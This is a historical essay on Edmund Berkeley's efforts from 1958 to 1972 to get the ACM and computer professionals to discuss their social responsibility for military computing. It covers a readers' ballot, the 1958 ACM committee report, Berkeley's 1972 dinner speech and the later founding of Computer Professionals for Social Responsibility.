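Berkeley's first evidence of what computer people thought was eight letters that arrived by mid-February 1958, all in favor of discussing social responsibility. He reported them in the April issue of Computers and Automation (1958) as a possible sign of "a significant majority of our readers". But one of the eight writers, Robert Huhn of Newark, Delaware, wanted to exclude most of what worried Berkeley. He thought the magazine should leave rockets, missiles and H-bombs to people who specialized in them, except when it was absolutely necessary to get involved.

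In April the magazine wrote to some 18,000 computer people, asking them to update their entries in a Who's Who of the field and offering them a subscription. It also enclosed a ballot, on which they could vote to "discuss and argue the social responsibility of computer scientists", vote to leave this to other people and stick to technical subjects, or write in another view. From April 10 to April 23, 365 people replied, but 148 of them filled in other parts of the form and left the ballot blank.

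| Response | Number | Share of the 217 votes | Share of the 18,000 letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, discuss | 118 | 54.4% | 0.7% |
| No, stick to technical subjects | 83 | 38.2% | 0.5% |
| Other views | 16 | 7.4% | 0.1% |
| Replied without voting | 148 | – | 0.8% |
| No reply | about 17,635 | – | 98.0% |

Berkeley called this a much more believable sample than the eight letters and concluded that a majority of the magazine's readers favored discussion. Even if the 217 voters had been a random sample, the vote would not quite have established a majority. The standard error of the "yes" share would have been √(0.544 × 0.456 / 217), or about 3.4 percentage points, and the usual margin of error is about twice that, so the true share could plausibly have been anywhere from 48% to 61%. The vote would still have been fairly good evidence that "yes" was ahead of "no".

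The voters came from the 2% of recipients who chose to reply, so they were not a random sample, and this matters more than their small number. There were 1.42 "yes" votes for every "no". An evenly divided profession would have produced the same result if 1.42% of the people who favored discussion voted and 1% of those who opposed it did. Berkeley had no way to detect such a small difference. The bias could also have run the other way, since people who are annoyed have a reason to vote too. The 148 blank ballots suggest that many people replied for the sake of the Who's Who, which probably made the sample less biased than one drawn from people who cared enough to write a letter.

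Not everyone who received the ballot read the magazine, either, since Berkeley was inviting them to subscribe. The question concerned only what a magazine should print, not whether computer scientists had a special responsibility or whether the ACM should take up the subject. Someone like Huhn could therefore answer "yes" while opposing much of Berkeley's program.

The ballot is better evidence of real opposition. Leaving aside the "other" votes, 59% favored discussion. If that was close to the true figure, eight people chosen at random would all have said "yes" only about 1.4% of the time, so the first eight letters almost certainly came from an unusually friendly group. Longo writes that about half of those who responded to Berkeley's call did not agree that the subject was their concern. That is more than the 38% who voted "no" on the ballot, but close to the 46% who voted either "no"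 or "other".

Berkeley did not consider the magazine bound by its readers' vote. In January he had asked readers whether to discuss the subject, but in May he wrote that a magazine had a duty to take up important subjects even if hardly anyone voted for them. He also reported that one reader had telephoned to say he planned to have his laboratory at MIT cancel its subscription.

### Other editors and two conferences

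In September 1958 Berkeley asked his fellow editors at 92 trade and technical magazines about their policy on discussing scientists' responsibility for what they develop. In December he announced that 60% of the magazines that replied would do so "on at least some occasions". The title of his article on the survey in the December issue of Computers and Automation referred to 50 magazines. If those were all the magazines that replied, 60% is 30 magazines, about a third of those he asked.

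Berkeley called the result unexpected and took it as a sign that science was affecting more and more of society. But "at least some occasions" is a low standard that Jordan, who wanted only an occasional article, would have met. The survey shows that many editors did not think the subject should be excluded, which weakens the argument that technical publications should avoid it altogether, but it does not show that they wanted the frequent discussion Berkeley had called for in May.

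By December he was also describing the duty more mildly. In the announcement, which Longo quotes, he wrote that a scientist had special knowledge and "perhaps special wisdom", and therefore a special duty to be informed and to spread information. Someone who thought the locksmith parable unfair to missile engineers could have accepted this duty.

The ACM had meanwhile helped to sponsor a public discussion of the social effects of computing, a panel on automation at the Western Joint Computer Conference in Los Angeles in May 1958. It ran the conference with two engineering societies. The proceedings include Lasswell's *The social consequences of automation* (1958), Schafer's *The social problems of automation* (1958) and Hurd's *The social problem of automation* (1958), which together take up ten pages. Harold Lasswell was a well-known political scientist, and Cuthbert Hurd had led IBM's early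 work on electronic computers.

So when Gorn wrote in September that the ACM had a purely scientific function, he was describing what he thought it should do more than what it did. The panel also suggests a partial answer to Carl Berkley, because a society without expertise in social science can invite a social scientist. But the panel was about automation, which members could discuss without asking whether their colleagues were helping to prepare a nuclear war. Someone could consistently welcome the panel and still fear the arguments over patriotism that Gorn predicted.

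The same conference took up social responsibility directly the following year, when it met in San Francisco from March 3 to 5. Frederick Wood of San Jose, one of Berkeley's first eight voters, contributed a paper, *The social responsibility of engineers and scientists* (1959). He reviewed the debate in Computers and Automation, where views ranged from conscientious objection to indifference to how others used one's work. He thought people were really arguing about an unstated hypothesis that civilization was in danger because social institutions adjusted too slowly to use new technology wisely.

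This moves the question away from the guilt of the individual engineer. It also makes Gorn's position harder to defend. A professional society is a social institution, so if the danger is that institutions adjust too slowly, a society that leaves the subject to others may add to the delay. Gorn could answer that legislatures and governments are the institutions that have to adjust, and that the ACM has no power over them. The ACM's Council was meeting in San Francisco that week, with the committee's report on its agenda.

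## The committee's report, the Council's decisions and what followed

The report before the Council in San Francisco began with a letter that Berkeley sent to Jack Moshman, the ACM's secretary, on June 2, 1958. Berkeley asked for a committee to study two questions, which Longo quotes from his papers. The first was whether computer scientists had a special responsibility to help advance socially desirable applications of computers and prevent undesirable ones. Atomic scientists, he wrote, had recognized a similar responsibility by publishing their Bulletin. The second was whether the committee, whatever its answer to the first, could recommend new socially desirable applications, such as using computers to help reduce unemployment.

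The Council acted quickly and, at a meeting in Urbana, Illinois, on June 11, authorized the president to appoint a committee. The committee was to consider "the social responsibilities of computer people" to promote desirable applications and help prevent undesirable ones. Computers and Automation printed this charge and the full report in its February 1959 issue.

This is close to Berkeley's first question, but he had asked whether a special responsibility existed. The Council assumed that computer people had responsibilities and dropped the word "special", which Keller had disputed. It also dropped Berkeley's second question, probably the least controversial part of his request, since even a purely scientific society could look for new applications.

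### The autumn meetings

The committee formed in September with Gorn as chairman. The other members were Jacobson, Berkeley and Melvin Shader, who worked for IBM in New York. According to their report, they met three times that autumn, and Longo describes two of the meetings.

On October 1, committee members worked through an eight-point agenda at the University of Pennsylvania. Berkeley's notes record a worry that computer scientists would become social scientists, and a doubt that anyone could model society mathematically. As a former actuary, Berkeley did not share that doubt. He proposed that the ACM hold panel discussions, and the final recommendations included this idea. Jacobson thought the notes overstated how much people understood and accepted the problem, and he wrote his own two-page synopsis.

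Gorn, Shader and Berkeley met again on October 25 at IBM's offices on Madison Avenue and chose Shader to draft a statement of about 1,000 words. Shader worked for IBM, a major military supplier that built the computers for SAGE. The three agreed that some work was obviously desirable, some was obviously undesirable, and a large amount fell in between. According to Berkeley's notes, there was a line somewhere between "what does not matter and what matters a hell of a lot". The committee finished its report on November 19.

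### What the report found

The first of the report's four findings is that every human being shares equally in a basic duty toward society, enforced partly by law and accepted partly as a matter of ethics. The second is that people also have special responsibilities, which depend on their knowledge, occupation and influence. These can conflict, and each person has to resolve the conflict for himself. In the introduction, the committee contrasted a highly trained scientist with a fur trapper in the north woods and suggested that computer people had a "heavier-than-average share of responsibility".

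The committee's answer to Keller was milder than Berkeley's, and Keller could have accepted most of it. In the locksmith article, computer scientists had a special responsibility because nobody could aim a missile without them. The committee derived that responsibility from a principle that covers every occupation, so the fur trapper has special responsibilities too.

The third finding applies the principle to computer people. It names four things that a computer person "cannot rightly" do, each with an example:

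- He cannot ignore his responsibilities. It is wrong to give the subject no thought.
- He cannot delegate them. It is wrong to accept an employer's orders without considering their morality, and if he disagrees he must "either argue the point or resign or both".
- He cannot neglect to think about how his special role can benefit or harm society. It would be wrong to share in applying computers to "the extermination of millions of people".
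- He cannot avoid deciding between conflicting responsibilities. If "the advancement of pure knowledge" conflicts with "science in the service of humanity", it would be wrong not to choose.

The examples sound more demanding than the duties, which are mostly to think. A man who thought hard about his work on ICBM guidance and decided to continue would arguably have met every duty. Even the sentence about resigning allows him to argue and stay, and it does not cover what he should do if he loses the argument. Only the example about extermination rules out a kind of work, and a believer in deterrence would say that his missile made extermination less likely. Still, the committee raised resignation more plainly than Berkeley had in May, and Gorn and an IBM employee both signed the document.

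The duty to choose between values helps explain how Gorn could sign the report after arguing in September for a purely scientific ACM. The report treats pure knowledge as one value among several, so a scientist who pursues it must still think about the others. But he may choose pure knowledge, as long as he does so deliberately.

The fourth finding sorts applications into three groups. The desirable ones include research on cancer and mental illness, the solution of traffic problems, and mechanical translation to help scientists understand one another. The only undesirable example, given in a passage from Pickering's warning, is an automatic decision to retaliate. The third group is for applications, "perhaps many", that the committee thought did not fit readily into either of the other two.

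The printed text does not support Longo's conclusion that the committee "clearly singled out missile guidance systems" as undesirable. It never mentions guidance, and the passage from Pickering concerns the decision to retaliate. A guidance computer steers the missile after that decision, whether a general or a machine has made it. Pickering's criticism applied more closely to people who worked on warning radar, but even they could answer that they wanted an officer to make the final decision.

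Since Pickering's system was only a forecast, many members with military jobs could have agreed with the finding and continued their work. Berkeley had pressed his colleagues about guidance in September, and its absence from the report suggests that he compromised, although he may have thought that the example about extermination covered it. The report also follows Jacobson's advice to avoid the dispute about loyalties. It lists a computer person's profession, employer, country and "mankind as a whole" without ranking them.

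The members finally agreed that their assignment did not include recommending an official position for the ACM. They asked the Council only to permit publication, to encourage discussion, and to keep the committee in existence.

### The Council's decisions

The committee presented its report on December 4, 1958, but the Council put off considering it because, according to Computers and Automation, members had had no chance to read it before the meeting. Gorn gave much the same reason in a letter to the committee a week later. This explanation is plausible, since the report was only fifteen days old and the Council had a member in England, though it could have been a pretext. On December 24, Berkeley complained to Gorn that the report was "bottled up".

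The report became public on January 7, 1959, and Berkeley's magazine printed it the next month, with a note that the report did not commit the Council or the ACM. The Council had not yet approved publication, and the magazine did not explain who had released the report. On March 4 the committee formally presented the report in San Francisco, and the Council accepted it.

| The committee's recommendation | The outcome |
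|---|---|
| Approve publication as the committee's own report, without binding the ACM | The Council accepted the report and left publication in Communications of the ACM to the editor-in-chief |
| Encourage study and discussion in various publications | No recorded decision |
| Approve forums at ACM meetings | No recorded decision, but the annual meeting that September included a session |
| Continue the committee on a stand-by basis | The Council agreed, after defeating a motion to discharge the committee |

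A Council member moved to discharge the committee, and Wilkes had written to warn about publications. Computers and Automation gave neither the mover's name nor the vote, so it is unclear whether the motion had two supporters or nearly half the Council.

Other apparent signs of resistance are weaker. The Council took no position on weapons, but nobody on the committee had proposed one. It gave the committee no new task, but the phrase "stand-by basis" came from the committee's own recommendation, which Berkeley had signed. The Council had also agreed to set up the committee within nine days of Berkeley's letter, and the president had appointed Berkeley to it. The leadership seems to have been cautious, with some real opposition that did not prevail.

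This judgment is tentative because nearly all the evidence comes from Berkeley's magazine or his papers. He complained about the delay in private, but had a reason to make the ACM look supportive in public. The magazine announced that the Council had "clearly established a procedure" for taking official notice of professional, ethical and social questions, which was an exaggeration, since the Council had only kept one committee going. The magazine may therefore have played down the opposition. Gorn's letter supports its account of the tabling, but he could have been repeating the official explanation.

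### The committee after March 1959

Communications of the ACM probably did not print the report as an article. Beebe's *A Complete Bibliography of Publications in Communications of the ACM* (2025) indexes the words in titles from 1958 and 1959, and neither "social" nor "responsibility" is among them. The report is also missing from *Communications of the ACM (CACM), Volume 2, 1959* in dblp, an online bibliography of computer science. Both bibliographies could have missed a short notice or a letter printed under a general heading.

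The session planned for the annual meeting took place at MIT on September 1, 1959. dblp's *14th ACM National Meeting 1959* confirms this independently of Berkeley, listing a session on "Social aspects of computing" with one paper, H. M. Elliott's "The computing machine: slave labor in a free society?" According to the October issue of Computers and Automation, Jacobson, the consultant Herbert Grosch and Louis Sutro, who had disputed Pickering's conclusions the year before, then opened a panel on social responsibility. Many in the audience joined the discussion, which lasted nearly three hours.

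During the session, Berkeley, Grosch and Evan Herbert, the editor of Data Control, suggested a "working group on socially desirable applications of computers", and 29 people signed up. The name covered only the half of the committee's charge that concerned useful applications, and it revived the question the Council had dropped in June 1958. Berkeley became acting secretary and collected the group's questionnaires at his company's address. The magazine added that the ACM's committee would continue "with a difference in emphasis", but did not explain the difference.

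By May 1961 the committee had sent the Council no further report, according to Computers and Automation (1961). It had arranged a session on the social implications of computers at each of two annual meetings, the one at MIT and presumably the one in 1960, which was the only other annual meeting since the Council's decision. This was more than its stand-by basis required, but not much for two years.

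The magazine reprinted the report that month because a reader wanted it to appear at least once a year. In an accompanying editorial, Berkeley acknowledged that people in military computing had questioned it. Many of them, he wrote, were working "loyally and patriotically" on armaments that would make aggression "look like a very bad idea to any rational enemy", a case he had left out of the locksmith parable.

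The subject returned to the ACM's program at its 1962 national conference. *Social aspects and responsibilities (A Panel Session)* (Brown, Abt and colleagues, 1962) covered computers in advanced defense systems, and the panel included Jacobson and Berkeley. So the ACM was willing to let Berkeley, its best-known critic of military computing, discuss weapons at its own conference, although the printed digest gave the panel only one page. It is unclear whether the committee arranged the panel or when the committee ceased to exist.

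### The 1972 anniversary dinner

In August 1972 the ACM held a dinner in Boston for its 25th anniversary and honored Berkeley and Franz Alt as founders. Alt spoke on "Reflections" and Berkeley on "Horizons". Walter Carlson, the ACM's president, later recalled that some members had asked the conference committee to keep Berkeley off the program. The organizers knew his opinions and let him speak anyway, but nobody had seen the speech in advance.

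Berkeley spoke for less than seven minutes. According to Longo, he predicted that mankind would be extinct in 500 years, pointed to nuclear weapons and carbon dioxide, and called for an association to prevent doomsday. He told people who were furthering military uses of computers to quit their jobs. He said the use of computers in the Vietnam War made him "ashamed of belonging to ...". He accused Honeywell by name of "atrocity engineering" for designing antipersonnel bombs.

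Grace Hopper, a programming pioneer who had worked with Berkeley in Aiken's laboratory, walked out during his speech, and several other prominent members followed her. The IEEE Computer Society's biography describes those who left as employees of the firms and military agencies he had attacked. When Berkeley finished, the toastmaster, Eric Weiss, proposed a toast to him as the founder of the ACM, and the people still in the room drank it.

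Berkeley had gone well beyond the report he signed in 1958, which left each person to judge an employer's orders. He now told his audience what their judgment should be. He also called it a "gross neglect of responsibility" that the ACM had no committees investigating whether computer applications were good or evil. This suggests that the 1958 committee had ended or become inactive by then. If it had lapsed while on stand-by, Berkeley was complaining about the result of an arrangement he had helped to recommend.

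The biography also states that the speech embarrassed the ACM's leaders and that the ACM "never publicly referred" to it. The second claim is slightly too strong because, according to Longo's notes, Carlson's recollection of the speech appeared in an obituary of Berkeley in Communications of the ACM in 1988, sixteen years later. The trade newspaper Computerworld had already reported the speech on its front page in August 1972.

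Most of the details come from Weiss, who described the evening in print and in a conversation with Longo in 2012. Longo also credits Weiss with the biography, so it does not independently confirm his story. Carlson did confirm that people left during the speech, and he added that nobody was surprised by who they were.

### Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility

The next large effort began outside the ACM in 1981, when researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center in California started a mailing list for people worried about the role of computers in nuclear war. Finn and DuPont (2020), in *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism*, describe how the list grew into Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, which took its name in 1982 and became a nonprofit the next year. One of its founders, Severo Ornstein, had worked on SAGE. The group modeled its local chapters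 on those of Physicians for Social Responsibility, a doctors' organization that opposed nuclear war. Its members had joined because of their concern about computers and nuclear war, so they did not first have to settle whether a scientific society should discuss weapons.

In discussions that Lucy Suchman often led, members debated whether to argue that military computing was wrong or that it would not work. Brian Cantwell Smith, the first president, strongly favored technical arguments, and most of the group's early public case was technical. The group warned in an early advertisement that "computer failure or human error" could start a nuclear war by accident, much as Pickering had feared in 1958.

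The group's main target was the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's 1983 plan for an automatic defense against Soviet missiles. Its members argued that the country could not trust such a system. They said the software would be so large and complex that it was likely to contain errors, that nobody could test it in a real attack beforehand, and that an enemy might attack in a way the designers had not expected. David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned from the project's advisory panel, also argued that the system could not meet its goals, although he did not share all of the group's objections to computers in nuclear weapons research.

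This argument was easier to defend than much of what Berkeley had written. Carl Berkley had objected that computer scientists were unqualified in the social sciences, but they were qualified to judge whether a program would work. A supporter of deterrence who wanted reliable weapons could also agree with it. By 1988–89 the group had 3,100 paying members in 21 chapters. Its members also had moral aims, and in 1984 Ornstein, Smith and Suchman argued that artificial intelligence should be kept out of decisions with potentially devastating consequences because it was unreliable. But an argument from unreliability applies only to machines that might fail, so Berkeley could not have used it against Honeywell in 1972, when he was condemning bombs for the harm they did by working as intended.
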